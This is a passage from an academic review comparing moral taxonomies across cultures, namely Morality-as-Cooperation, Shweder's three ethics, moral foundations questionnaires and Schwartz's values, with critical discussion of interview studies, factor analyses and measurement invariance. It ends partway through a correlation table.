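Curry and colleagues also found conflicts between the morals in the original 60 societies. There were 18 examples besides the Chuuk case, half of them between helping family and helping the group. They had the impression that societies resolve such conflicts differently. Societies differ in whether family or group comes first, and some impose an overwhelming duty of revenge while others put group solidarity above it.

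This was only an impression, because the coding recorded whether a moral was present and not how strongly people held it. The paragraph counts do not rank the morals either, since they also depend on how broadly the researchers defined each category and what ethnographers chose to record.

The theory predicts that people will give most weight to the kinds of cooperation that benefit them most. Curry and colleagues suggest that fairness was rare partly because people in these societies dealt more often with kin and superiors than with strangers of equal status. Enke's *Market exposure and human morality* offers some indirect support from the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Trust, helpful behaviour and universalist moral values were more prominent in the folklore of groups with more trade and money. This fits the idea that cooperation with strangers changes what people emphasise, although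 Enke's measures do not correspond to the seven morals.

Even thinkers within a single tradition can rank the same two morals in opposite orders. Wong notes that Confucius thought a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian philosopher Xunzi held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Wong doubts that such conflicts always have one correct answer and favours a pluralism that stops short of extreme relativism.

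### The questionnaire

The Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire is designed to measure how strongly people hold each moral. It has 42 items in two sections. Respondents rate how much various considerations matter when they judge right and wrong (Relevance) and how much they agree with moral statements (Judgment). MAC predicts that the strength of each moral varies independently, which should produce seven distinct factors.

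Curry and colleagues report that four studies supported the seven-factor model. The support was uneven: *Validation of Morality as Cooperation Questionnaire in Turkey* notes that the Relevance section fitted the original data well, but that the Judgment section and the full questionnaire did not. (Turkish researchers have since compared MAC with moral foundations theory as well.)

Newer studies in other countries also favour the Relevance section. *Cross-Cultural Validation of the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire in Brazil* tested 223 Brazilian participants and found that this section was reliable, fitted the model well and showed measurement invariance with the original American sample. In *Morality-as-Cooperation Theory in Iran*, Nejat and Hazrati (2025) gave a Persian translation to online respondents and found internal consistency above 0.70 for Relevance. That figure does not show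 whether Iranian and American scores are comparable.

These studies add evidence about structure that ethnographies can't provide, but only from a handful of countries and from people who can fill in a questionnaire. They do not yet show whether the seven morals form separate factors among people like the Maasai or the Chuuk, whose ethnographies supplied the evidence for the content claim.

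## Interviews and the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity

Ethnographies record what outsiders thought a community valued, but in an interview people can explain in their own words why something is wrong. Shweder and his colleagues collected such explanations in Bhubaneswar and built their taxonomy from them. They claim that every culture relies on the ethics of autonomy, community and divinity, but to different degrees.

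### Three ideas of a person

Each ethic rests on a different idea of what a person is. In the ethics of autonomy, a person is an individual with preferences and rights, and morality protects people's freedom to pursue what they want as long as they don't harm others or treat them unjustly. In the ethics of community, a person holds roles, such as daughter, teacher or member of a caste, and morality means fulfilling the duties of those roles. In the ethics of divinity, a person is a spiritual being within a sacred order and should keep body and soul pure, so a degrading act can be wrong even if it hurts nobody.

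The taxonomy classifies reasons, so one act can fall under all three ethics. Someone who disapproves of drunkenness might say that drunks injure people, that a drunken father neglects his family, or that drink defiles the body.

Haidt (1992) explains in *Moral Judgment, Affect, and Culture* that the earlier psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg treated talk of duty and community as an immature form of reasoning about justice. Shweder instead treats it as a separate ethic that can be as sophisticated as any other.

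### The interviews in Bhubaneswar

Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller (1987), in *Culture and moral development*, interviewed adults and children aged 5 to 13 in Bhubaneswar, from Brahman and "Untouchable" families, at the top and bottom of the caste order. They compared these families with Christian and Jewish families in Hyde Park, a university neighbourhood of Chicago.

The interviewers presented 39 incidents. Some broke local rules, such as a widow eating fish or an eldest son having his hair cut the day after his father's death. Others would be familiar anywhere, such as ignoring an accident victim or breaking a promise to one's son. The interviewers asked how serious each act was, and whether the rule against it could be changed or would apply elsewhere.

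They adapted these questions from the psychologist Elliot Turiel, who uses them to separate morality from convention. In his theory, even young children understand that hitting someone is wrong in any country, while wearing jeans to school is wrong only if the school requires a uniform.

All the Indian groups treated rules about food, clothing and sex roles as universal moral obligations. They often considered breaking such a rule worse than an act Turiel would classify as immoral. The Americans regarded some of the same rules as conventions. Shweder and colleagues concluded that people in Bhubaneswar saw the social order as a moral order, and so made little or no use of the idea of a convention.

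The three ethics came later, from an analysis of Hindu respondents' explanations. According to a summary on LensCulture, Shweder and colleagues used hierarchical cluster analysis, which groups the most similar themes, then merges the most similar groups into larger ones. The researcher usually decides when to stop merging, and stopping earlier or later would produce more or fewer clusters. The analysis is therefore only limited evidence that there are three ethics rather than some other number.

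### The widow and the fish

Turiel, Killen and Helwig objected in 1987 that the two populations might share a morality but hold different beliefs about the world. People in Bhubaneswar believed that eating fish would stimulate a widow's sexual appetite, and that she would then act on her desires and offend her dead husband's spirit. Americans would presumably also condemn insulting a spouse, but they don't believe that a widow insults her husband by eating fish.

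They also noted that the Americans in the study made few conventional judgments, although Turiel and his colleagues usually found many. The questions may have pushed everyone towards moral answers and hidden whatever idea of convention the Indian respondents had.

If beliefs about harm explain the results, the ethics of community and divinity may be a morality of harm combined with unfamiliar beliefs about what causes harm. A better test would use acts that people condemn even though they think the acts harm nobody.

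### Offensive acts without a victim

Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) ran such a test in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* They interviewed 360 people in Recife, in Brazil's poor north-east; Porto Alegre, in its prosperous south; and Philadelphia. The sample from each city included 30 adults and 30 children of high socioeconomic status, and the same numbers of low status. The adults were aged 19 to 26, and the high-status adults were all university students.

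In one story, a woman cuts up her old flag and cleans her bathroom with it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car kills it. In a story told only to adults, a man has sex with a dead chicken, then cooks and eats it. Interviewers asked whether anyone was hurt, whether seeing the act would bother the respondent, whether the person should be stopped or punished, and whether it would be all right for another country to have such a custom.

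The table shows percentages averaged across the stories. In the "no harm" column, Haidt and colleagues counted only cases that the respondent explicitly called both harmless and bothersome.

| Group | Adults: stop or punish | Adults: wrong everywhere | Adults: wrong everywhere, no harm | Children: wrong everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recife, low status | 63% | 70% | 76% | 93% |
| Recife, high status | 35% | 26% | 33% | 82% |
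| Porto Alegre, low status | 57% | 64% | 79% | 86% |
| Porto Alegre, high status | 34% | 29% | 28% | 58% |
| Philadelphia, low status | 63% | 63% | 60% | 72% |
| Philadelphia, high status | 19% | 14% | 10% | 25% |

This is a good reply to Turiel. The adult groups did not differ significantly in how often they saw harm, and the gaps between them remained largely intact when the cases where they saw it were excluded. The exclusion was thorough, since Haidt and colleagues counted even the spirit of the dead mother in a story about a broken promise as a possible victim.

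They also answered the complaint about the questions. Respondents in Philadelphia clearly distinguished pushing a child off a swing from breaking a uniform rule or eating with one's hands. Respondents in Recife distinguished them less clearly, and low-status children there hardly did so. But Brazilian adults did make the distinction, so the idea of convention is not limited to Americans.

On his website, Haidt says that variation between social classes was much greater than variation between Brazil and the United States. This is true of adults. The share who called an act wrong everywhere differed by an average of 43 percentage points between classes and 9 between countries. Among children, the gap between classes (29 points) was about as large as the gap between countries (31). The high-status adults were all university students, which may explain some of their similarity across countries.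 Class also coincided with race in Philadelphia, where all the low-status respondents were Black and all the high-status ones White, but race can't explain the class gap in Porto Alegre, where everyone interviewed was White.

Haidt and colleagues make a further claim, that harm predicts moral judgment best in permissive groups and feeling bothered predicts it best in groups that moralise. They measured how often each answer agreed with the judgment that an act was wrong everywhere. However, two unrelated yes-or-no answers also agree some of the time. If people say yes to one with probability *p* and to the other with probability *q*, the expected agreement is

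*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

The expected figures below are rough, because they use the overall averages for children's answers about harm and being bothered.

| Groups | Answer compared with "wrong everywhere" | Expected if unrelated | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four permissive groups | Someone was hurt | 58% | 66% |
| Four permissive groups | It would bother me | 46% | 55% |
| Seven moralising groups | Someone was hurt | 45% | 56% |
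| Seven moralising groups | It would bother me | 59% | 70% |

In both kinds of group, people's answers about harm and about feeling bothered predicted their moral judgments better than chance by about the same amount. The reported difference could therefore come entirely from how often people said yes to each question. This doesn't affect the main finding, that many people condemn acts they consider harmless.

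### Reasons that fit no category

After each story, respondents explained their judgment, and Haidt sorted the explanations by ethic. He counted any explanation that mentioned harm as autonomy. The Philadelphia students appealed to autonomy in 59% of their explanations, and low-status adults in Recife did so in 15%. Divinity accounted for 12% of adults' explanations and was the most common category only for the chicken story.

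A second coder agreed closely with Haidt (kappa = 0.89). This shows that two people can apply the scheme consistently, but not that the speakers themselves would recognise its categories. Some reasons could also fit more than one ethic. Haidt and colleagues left "Because he broke his promise" unclassified because it might appeal to a contract, a family duty or just a rule.

That caution partly addresses the criticism that coders impose the three ethics. Haidt and colleagues needed an extra category for explanations that just restated the rule, such as "Because it's wrong to eat your dog". This category contained 11% of adults' explanations, and another 22% fitted no category. Among low-status adults in Recife, the three ethics together covered only about half of the explanations.

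The three categories are broad enough to fit most reasons, which raises the question of whether any evidence could count against the taxonomy. The leftovers show that some reasons don't fit, but many of them had no clear moral content, so they don't establish a fourth ethic. The developmental psychologist Lene Jensen has since written a coding manual that divides each ethic into 13 to 16 narrower types of reason, which allows more specific predictions.

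### A questionnaire for the three ethics

In *The Community, Autonomy, and Divinity Scale (CADS)*, Guerra and Giner-Sorolla (2010) turned Jensen's manual into 107 questionnaire items, such as "It respects family traditions". Respondents rate how important each consideration is when they judge something right or wrong. Fifteen judges assigned every item to one of the three ethics, and Guerra and Giner-Sorolla discarded items on which too few judges agreed. They then tested the rest on 275 British students and dropped items that did not clearly belong to a single factor.

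This procedure favours a three-part structure because it removes items that don't fit one, but the simple three-factor model still fitted poorly in a comparison of 288 Brazilian students with 97 British-born ones. Its comparative fit index was 0.81, where 1 is perfect and researchers often look for at least 0.90. Splitting each ethic in two raised the index to 0.90. Community became family and social rules, divinity became religious rules and the laws of nature, and autonomy became respecting rights and violating them. A model that grouped these six factors under the original three ethics did equally well on this index, though it fell short on another.

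The two parts of divinity, religious rules and the laws of nature, are only weakly related. Among the Brazilians, they correlated at 0.31, about the same as the correlation between religious rules and family (0.32), which is part of community. Personal religiosity correlated at 0.73 with religious rules but only 0.06 with the laws of nature. People who object to an act as unnatural may therefore have a different concern from those who object to it as sinful.

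The autonomy items showed scalar invariance between the two countries. Four of the 15 community items and one of the 18 divinity items did not, so the scale has partial invariance on those ethics. But 97 Britons are too few for a sensitive test. Across the two samples, autonomy ranked highest and divinity lowest, though Brazilians gave religious rules more weight than Britons did. Students tend to favour autonomy, so this order may not hold for either country as a whole.

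Guerra and Giner-Sorolla warned that a scale developed in two Christian cultures might not suit other cultures. Their later chapter, *Investigating the three ethics in emerging adulthood* (2015), is about young adults in five countries and cites census data from Brazil, Israel, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

### Religion and age

The ethics people use also depend on their religious outlook. For *Moral divisions within countries between orthodoxy and progressivism*, Jensen interviewed 80 Indians and Americans aged 35 to 55 about issues such as divorce and suicide during terminal illness. In both countries, religious conservatives appealed more to divinity and liberals more to autonomy, while the two groups used community about equally. Indian and American liberals differed little from each other, as did Indian and American conservatives.

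A conservative Hindu and a conservative American both argued that only God should take a life. The Hindu added that someone who committed suicide would not be reincarnated. Jensen's scheme classifies this added reason under divinity, but Turiel could describe it as a belief about harm. Where people believe that souls can suffer, it is hard to separate beliefs about harm from the ethics of divinity.

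Jensen also proposes that people's use of the three ethics changes with age. Children everywhere use the ethic of autonomy early, when they talk about harm and people's needs, and their use of it stays fairly constant afterwards. Use of community grows as people's concerns extend from family to friends and school, and then to society. In cultures where people think of God as abstract and remote, divinity appears mainly in adolescence. The proposal doesn't specify which ethic a culture uses most.

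*Moral reasoning among children in India*, a study of 144 children, partly supports Jensen's account. Older children appealed to community more than younger ones did, but the younger children already appealed to divinity. Her account allows for this because she predicts that appeals to divinity start late only where ideas of God are abstract. She also allows autonomy to decline in strongly collectivist or religious cultures. These exceptions are reasonable, but each makes her account harder to refute.

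Haidt and colleagues' figures show a different trend. Community made up 34% of children's explanations but 24% of adults', while autonomy made up 20% of children's and 31% of adults'. Nearly all the difference was in the high-status groups, whose adults were university students. The comparison is imperfect because the adults also heard an extra story. Following the same people as they grow up would be a better test.

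### Many goods and no common ranking

Shweder holds that moral goods such as freedom, loyalty and purity are universal but plural, and that they conflict with one another, so no culture can honour all of them fully. He therefore doesn't expect cultures to agree on how to rank the three ethics. Haidt and colleagues quote his phrase for this kind of position, "universalism without uniformity". On this view, a society that puts duty before choice isn't less morally developed than one that does the opposite, because both sacrifice something of value.

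Sleeping arrangements are an everyday example. Shweder and two colleagues recorded who slept beside whom on one night in 160 Bhubaneswar families and found no fixed pattern. In one family, the father slept with his six-year-old daughter and the mother with their two younger children. Parents who want privacy as a couple can't easily have it if they also think small children should never sleep alone.

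According to an article about this research in Items & Issues (2000), cultural differences that remain after ruling out practical limits, such as lack of space, come from how people rank values and what they believe about causes. Shweder's pluralism is therefore compatible with part of Turiel's objection. Two communities may behave differently because they rank the same goods differently, disagree about the facts, or both.

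Under this taxonomy, cultures share three kinds of moral reasons but may prioritize them differently. The taxonomy also describes much less structure than Schwartz's circle does, since it doesn't specify how strongly the three ethics should correlate. A culture in which nobody used one of the ethics would be evidence against the taxonomy, as would a common kind of moral reason that fit none of them.

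Describing how a culture ranks its values can also hide disagreement among its members. *Moral lives across cultures* objects that people aren't copies of their culture, since they criticise and resist its norms and sometimes change them. The interviews support this. In their responses to the offensive stories, students in Philadelphia were closer to students in Recife than to poorer adults in their own city, and Jensen's American liberals reasoned more like Indian liberals than like American conservatives.

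## Moral foundations questionnaires across populations

Moral foundations theory expands Shweder's three ethics into a longer list of moral concerns, and researchers test it mainly with questionnaires. They have used the first Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-1) in hundreds of studies and dozens of cultures. People's answers often group roughly into the foundations the theory proposes. But the foundations relate to one another differently from country to country, and researchers can't safely compare national averages on every foundation.

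### The first questionnaire

The MFQ-1 has 30 items, six for each of the five foundations, in two parts of 15. In the relevance part, respondents rate how much various considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One fairness item is "Whether or not some people were treated differently from others". In the judgment part, they rate their agreement with moral statements, also from 0 to 5. One purity item is "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". A person's score for a foundation is the average of its items.

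The questionnaire's developers call care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment, and call loyalty, authority and purity "binding" because they hold groups together. In the United States, liberals tend to score slightly higher on the individualizing foundations, and conservatives score higher on the binding ones.

The early evidence came mostly from visitors to YourMorals.org, an academic website where people answered questionnaires to learn about their own morals. Nearly 95% of them came from Western industrialized democracies. A five-factor model fit their answers better than one- or two-factor models. Visitors from Asia scored higher on loyalty and purity than Western visitors, but people who seek out an English-language website about morality probably aren't typical of people in Asia.

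*Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) summarises later studies. In several other countries, a five-factor model also fit better than models with fewer factors, but its fit was still well below the usual standards. Internal consistency often fell short of the conventional 0.70, and it was especially low for care and fairness in less WEIRD populations. When Atari and two colleagues compared Iran with the United States, they did not find even configural invariance.

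### Conflicting results on the five factors

Two large studies of a 20-item short form seem to contradict each other. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz tested the form in 30 societies and report in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* (2019) that the five factors appear in both WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, although the items' loadings differ between the two.

Researchers at the University of Oregon gave the short form to students in 27 countries and couldn't fit the five-factor model in any of the first nine they tried. Each time, the estimated correlation between at least one pair of foundations was above 1, which is impossible. This often happens when a model has more separate factors than the data support.

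The researchers then pooled the nine countries and looked for a better way to group the items. Only 10 of the 20 items were most closely tied to the foundation they were meant to measure. A revised model ran in six of the next nine countries, but in only two of the last nine. In the six countries where it ran, the comparative fit index was 0.87. It fell to 0.82 when the researchers required equal loadings, and to 0.62 when they also required equal intercepts.

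Both results can be true, partly because the two studies grouped countries differently. The Oregon researchers fitted the model to each country separately, while Atari and colleagues criticise Doğruyol and colleagues for reducing the world to two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD. Suppose authority and purity correlate at 0.98 in half the countries of a group and at 0.60 in the other half. If the countries have similar averages and spreads, the correlation across the whole group is about 0.79. The model can then separate the two foundations, even though people in half the countries hardly distinguish them.

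Sample size may also matter. Each Oregon sample had between 139 and 411 students, and small samples produce impossible estimates more often. The researchers also showed everyone the items in the same order, which may have inflated the correlations between neighbouring items. But two other questionnaires in the same survey fitted better across countries, so data quality is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

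The studies agree that if loadings differ between WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures, metric invariance fails and researchers can't use the short form to compare the two groups' averages, even if all five factors are present in both.

### Why fairness became two foundations

The MFQ-1 combined two ideas of fairness, equality and proportionality, in one score. If two colleagues share a bonus of €1,000 and one of them did 70% of the work, equality requires €500 each, while proportionality requires €700 for that colleague and €300 for the other.

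Critics had complained that the theory neglected equality, and other researchers had found that people's beliefs about equality were separable from their beliefs about merit. Atari and colleagues therefore split fairness into two foundations, equality and proportionality, in the MFQ-2. In their mostly American third study, the old fairness score correlated at 0.33 with equality and 0.20 with proportionality, while the two new scores were uncorrelated (0.02). In 19 other countries, the correlation between equality and proportionality averaged 0.21 and ranged from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. It tended to be weaker in more WEIRD countries, but the standard error of that trend was almost as large as the trend.

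Adding a foundation doesn't contradict the theory. Its founders have said they don't know how many foundations there are, and they require a foundation to be widespread but not necessarily universal. This openness is reasonable in a young theory, but it makes the list of foundations hard to refute, because more can always be added.

### From 116 statements to 36

Atari and colleagues developed and tested the MFQ-2 in three studies, the first of which had three parts.

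| Study | Participants | Countries | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 840 | India, United States | Reduce 116 statements to 90 |
| 1b | 971 | India, Iran, United States | Reduce 90 to 71 |
| 1c | 1,549 | China, Ecuador, United States | Reduce 71 to 50, including one new statement |
| 2 | 3,902 | 19 others | Reduce 50 to 36, then test invariance and the links among foundations |
| 3 | 1,410 | Canada, India, United States | Compare the MFQ-2 with the MFQ-1 and other scales |

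The revised questionnaire no longer uses the relevance format, which had lowered internal consistency and confused some researchers. Respondents now rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely well). At each stage of development, its developers discarded statements that nearly everyone rated the same way, that were only weakly related to their foundation, or that repeated another statement. In the last round, they removed 14 statements tied to more than one foundation. The final questionnaire has six statements per foundation.

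The item selection narrowed what some of the scales measure. The supplement by Atari and colleagues shows that the original equality items included one on equal opportunities in life and one on free basic services such as health care, but both were dropped in Study 1b. The six remaining items all concern equal money, resources or rewards, as in "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income". Someone who cares deeply about equal rights but accepts unequal incomes will therefore get a low score for equality.

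Purity also became narrower in practice. Its three strongest items are about chastity, virginity before marriage and unusual sexual fetishes. The items about natural medicines, foul language and treating the body as a temple are only weakly related to it.

### Comparing averages in 19 countries

The six-factor model fitted the pooled answers from Study 2 very well (comparative fit index 0.979) when Atari and colleagues allowed each item to load on several foundations. Four of the 36 items then loaded more strongly on authority than on their own foundation, though one only marginally. When they required each item to belong to a single foundation and fitted the model across all the countries, the index was 0.896, just under the usual minimum of 0.90. They regard this as strong evidence of configural invariance. Internal consistency was clearly better than for the MFQ-1, at 0.73 or above for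 every foundation in every country.

Atari and colleagues tested the stricter levels with a method called alignment. It chooses each country's average and spread so that most loadings and intercepts are nearly the same everywhere and only a few differ a lot, without forcing them to be equal. They considered a foundation comparable if no more than 25% of these parameters differed.

| Foundation | Loadings that differed | Intercepts that differed |
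|---|---|---|
| Care | 0% | 5.3% |
| Equality | 0% | 21.9% |
| Proportionality | 0% | 11.4% |
| Loyalty | 0% | 24.6% |
| Authority | 0% | 16.7% |
| Purity | 2.6% | 39.5% |

The MFQ-2's loadings hardly differed across the 19 countries, a large improvement on the short form of the MFQ-1. Intercepts were less consistent. Each foundation has six items, so it has 114 intercepts across the countries. For loyalty, 28 of them differed, and one more would have put it over the limit. Purity clearly failed, with 45. Atari and colleagues advise caution when comparing countries on purity, yet they later say that MFQ-2 scores in general are meaningfully comparable across cultures, which by their own criterion is true of the other five foundations but not of purity.

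Alignment also can't detect a bias that affects all of a foundation's items equally. If people in one country tend to agree with any statement, the method will treat their higher ratings as a real difference. The results from Japan suggest that such habits matter, since Japan had the lowest average of the 19 countries on every foundation except purity, where it was close to the lowest.

| Country | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
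|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 3.56 | 4.37 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 2.94 | 3.73 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.27 | 3.14 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |
| Peru | 3.62 | 2.63 | 3.75 | 3.73 | 3.81 | 3.00 |

Ranking the foundations within each country avoids part of this problem. Either equality or purity ranked last in each of the 19 countries, but the top foundation varied among care, proportionality, loyalty and authority. Equality may rank low partly because of its questionnaire items, since many people who favour equality would still not want everyone to earn the same.

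Atari and colleagues also related the averages to an index of cultural distance from the United States, available for 14 of the 19 countries. People in more distant cultures tended to score higher on all six foundations. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.25 for five of them and 0.43 for purity. A tendency to agree with questionnaire statements could produce small positive correlations on every foundation. This explains the stronger correlation for purity less well, but the purity averages are also the least comparable.

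### How the foundations are connected

Researchers can use the MFQ-2 to test whether people everywhere separate individualizing from binding concerns. Atari and colleagues drew a network for each country, in which a line joins two foundations if they remain related after allowing for the other four. They then used a program to search for clusters of closely connected foundations.

In a network of MFQ-1 scores from 262,629 Americans, care and fairness formed one cluster, almost separate from loyalty, authority and purity. The MFQ-2 network for 515 Americans was similar, with care and equality in one cluster and the other four foundations in another. Among the 19 countries of Study 2, only Ireland and New Zealand shared this pattern. In Peru, equality and purity formed their own cluster, and in the remaining 16 countries all six foundations formed a single cluster. Atari and colleagues conclude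 that the sharp division is a WEIRD phenomenon.

This is a serious problem for anyone who summarises a country's morality with two scores. However, France, Belgium and Switzerland also had a single cluster, so not all WEIRD countries show the division. The networks also don't correct for people who agree with most statements, whose answers would make all six foundations more likely to cluster together.

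The foundation with the strongest overall links to the other foundations also varied by country. It was authority in 14 countries, loyalty in Argentina, Egypt and Saudi Arabia, equality in Belgium, and proportionality in Morocco. With only about 205 people per country, some of these differences may be due to chance.

### Religion, politics and gender

Across the 19 countries, people on the political right scored lower on care and equality and higher on the other four foundations. Equality scores were partly U-shaped across the political spectrum, with people at both extremes scoring higher than the straight-line trend predicts.

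Muslims scored higher than Christians and people without a religion on every foundation, with the largest gap on purity (3.94, against 3.21 and 2.45). But by a rough count, 84% of the Muslims lived in Egypt, Morocco, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, so religion is hard to separate from region. Atari and colleagues also conclude that moral values differ more between religions than between nations, citing a model in which the variation between religions was six times as large. But the model seems to predict religiosity rather than moral values, and people without a religion naturally differ from Christians and Muslims on that.

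The gap between men and women appeared to vary greatly by country, but almost all of the difference between the two extremes comes from corrections for small samples and unreliable measurement. On a measure that combines all six foundations, the corrected gap ranged from 0.36 standard deviations in France to 2.13 in Mexico. Before correction, the gaps in those countries were 0.46 and 0.56.

Study 3 tested whether the foundations relate to other traits as the theory predicts, and 17 of 18 predictions held. For example, care correlated at 0.63 with empathic concern, and purity at 0.72 with religiosity. Across 30 outcomes, the MFQ-2 explained 37% of the variance on average, compared with 30% for the MFQ-1. Because 82% of the participants were American, the study shows that the new questionnaire works better in the United States but can't establish that the same links hold in Egypt or Japan.

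### Who the 25 populations are

The 25 populations are the five countries of Study 1, the 19 of Study 2 and Canada. The invariance tests covered only the 19 in Study 2, which do not include the United States or the two most populous countries, India and China. No other country in South or Southeast Asia was included either, and the only countries from sub-Saharan Africa were Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa.

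Most participants belonged to online survey panels. In Study 2, the survey company Qualtrics recruited about 205 people per country, aiming for a realistic mix of ages, genders and political views. Economic sanctions prevented the researchers from paying participants in Iran, so the sample there was 100 people who responded to advertisements on social media. Language also narrowed some samples, since Belgians and Swiss answered in French, while Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans answered in English. The article lists the Moroccans as answering in Spanish.

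Online panels exclude people who are offline or can't read a questionnaire, even when quotas make the panel resemble a country in age and gender. Atari and colleagues acknowledge that they included nobody from traditional small-scale communities, where people live by subsistence and deal mostly with kin and neighbours. They also had no suitable measures of other candidate foundations, such as honour, liberty and ownership.

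### Independent checks of the MFQ-2

Zakharin and Bates tested the MFQ-2 in the United States and the United Kingdom in 2023. Their results supported its structure, except that loyalty split into loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's nation. The original data had already suggested this split, since the three loyalty items about one's country had loadings of at least 0.70, while the three about teams and communities had loadings below 0.40. A Turkish study published in 2024 also supported the six foundations.

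The most detailed check outside the West comes from Ghana. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) reanalyses data from 1,049 trainee teachers at the University of Education, Winneba, who completed the MFQ-2 on paper, in English, in 2022. A model with six separate foundations fitted well (comparative fit index 0.980). A model that grouped them into individualizing and binding foundations fitted about equally well (0.978), so the fit figures alone don't count against the grouping.

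In the second model, the two groups of foundations correlated at 0.97, which makes them almost indistinguishable. Five foundations loaded above 0.90 on their group, but equality loaded at only 0.41. Multiplying the figures along the path between two foundations gives the correlation that the model implies. This is at least 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.90, or about 0.79, for care and loyalty, which belong to different groups, but at most 0.41 for care and equality, which belong to the same group. The Ghanaian trainees who cared most about suffering were therefore much more likely to value loyalty than equal incomes.

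The results are harder to interpret because internal consistency was low for purity (0.58) and for the individualizing foundations combined (0.40), though it was 0.85 for the binding ones. The researchers suggest that culture or language may have affected how people understood the items. Men and women interpreted the questionnaire similarly enough to compare their average scores, but the study covered only Ghana, so it can't show whether Ghanaian scores are comparable with those from other countries. The participants were a convenience sample of students with an average age of 24 and may differ from older or less educated Ghanaians.

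## Whether the taxonomies agree with one another

If a taxonomy describes values that all humans share, researchers with different starting points should produce similar lists. The four taxonomies overlap on helping one's own people, deferring to authority and treating others fairly. They differ elsewhere, partly because they classify different things and partly because their authors disagree about what morality includes.

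| | Schwartz's basic values | Morality-as-Cooperation (MAC) | Three ethics | Moral foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories | 10 (also 4 or 19) | 7 | 3 | 5, later 6 |
| What they classify | Life goals | Cooperative behaviour that people consider good | Reasons for moral judgments | Moral intuitions |
| Source material | Three requirements of human life; earlier values surveys | Game theory and evolutionary biology | Interviews in Bhubaneswar | Earlier research on morality, culture and evolution |
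| What is universal | Content, structure and, roughly, the average ranking | Content and seven separate factors, but not the ranking | Content, but not the emphasis | Widespread concerns, on which each culture builds its own virtues |

### Which categories match

The next table pairs each concern with its closest category in each taxonomy. The matches are approximate.

| Concern | Schwartz | MAC | Three ethics | Moral foundations (MFQ-2) |
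|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people close to oneself | Benevolence | Family, group | Community | Care, loyalty |
| The welfare of strangers | Universalism | None | Autonomy | Care |
| Deferring to superiors and custom | Conformity, tradition | Respect | Community | Authority |
| Equal shares | Universalism | Fairness | Autonomy | Equality |
| Rewards that match contributions | None | None | Autonomy | Proportionality |
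| Returning favours | None | Reciprocity | Autonomy or community | None |
| Courage | None | Bravery | None | None |
| Respecting property | None | Property | Autonomy | None |
| Purity and sanctity | None | None | Divinity | Purity |
| Independence | Self-direction | None | Autonomy | None |
| Safety | Security | None | None | None |
| Success, power, pleasure, excitement | Achievement, power, hedonism, stimulation | None | None | None |

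Some gaps between the taxonomies only reflect differences in scope. MAC has no category for achievement or stimulation because it covers only morality, and few people consider seeking excitement a moral duty. MAC's lack of a purity category is a real disagreement with moral foundations theory, since both are meant to map the moral domain.

Similar names can also mislead. Schwartz's power includes wealth, which might seem to match MAC's property, but wanting possessions is different from respecting other people's. Curry and colleagues gave 469 Americans the MAC questionnaire and parts of the Schwartz Value Survey (SVS). The importance people gave to wealth correlated at −0.35 with MAC's property scale in the Judgment section and at −0.03 with the one in the Relevance section. The −0.35 may be an artefact, because all three property items in the Judgment section are reverse-scored statements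 such as "It's acceptable to steal food if you are starving", so someone who agrees with everything gets a low score for property.

### Shared ancestry

Agreement between taxonomies is stronger evidence if their authors worked independently, and some of them didn't. Haidt writes on his website that moral foundations theory owes a great deal to Shweder's three ethics. Its care and fairness foundations correspond to Shweder's ethic of autonomy, its loyalty and authority foundations to community, and its purity foundation to divinity. Purity in one list and divinity in the other are therefore closer to one finding than to two.

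Haidt and a colleague surveyed Schwartz's theory, among others, when they drew up the original list of moral foundations in 2004. Curry and colleagues point out that the designers of the MFQ-1 also screened its items for their correlations with SVS items, so some of the agreement between the two questionnaires results from that screening.

MAC is the most independent of the four taxonomies because its categories come from game theory. Its agreement with moral foundations theory on loyalty, deference and fairness is therefore more informative than agreement among the other three, although those three were already in print when Curry was writing.

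### Moral concerns on the circle of values

A meta-analysis of five large cross-cultural samples (32,492 people) related moral foundations to Schwartz's values. People who put self-transcendence above self-enhancement tended to score higher on the individualizing foundations, and those who put conservation above openness to change tended to score higher on the binding ones. In *Basic value orientations and moral foundations*, Zapko-Willmes, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) hypothesised that these same pairs would correlate and share genetic influences.

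The correlations also rose and fell in a wave around the circle, as Schwartz's theory predicts for any outside variable related to values. An idealised wave has the form

*r*(θ) = *a* cos(θ − φ)

where θ is a value's position on the circle, φ is the position where the correlation peaks and *a* is its height there. Suppose care peaks at universalism with a correlation of 0.40, and the ten values are evenly spaced. Its correlation would be 0.32 with benevolence and self-direction, on either side of universalism, and −0.40 with power, on the opposite side. Two numbers would then describe how care relates to all ten values.

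Each theory predicted some moral attitudes and behaviour that the other missed, so the foundations add information to a person's value scores and are more than directions on the circle.

An early test of the Community, Autonomy, and Divinity Scale (CADS) allows a similar comparison for the three ethics. About 140 people in Britain completed both the CADS and the SVS. The table lists the correlations in the order in which the SVS values appear around the circle.

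| Schwartz value | Autonomy | Community | Divinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.46 | −0.08 | −0.19 |
| Stimulation | 0.04 | −0.23 | −0.18 |
| Hedonism | 0.19 | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Power | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
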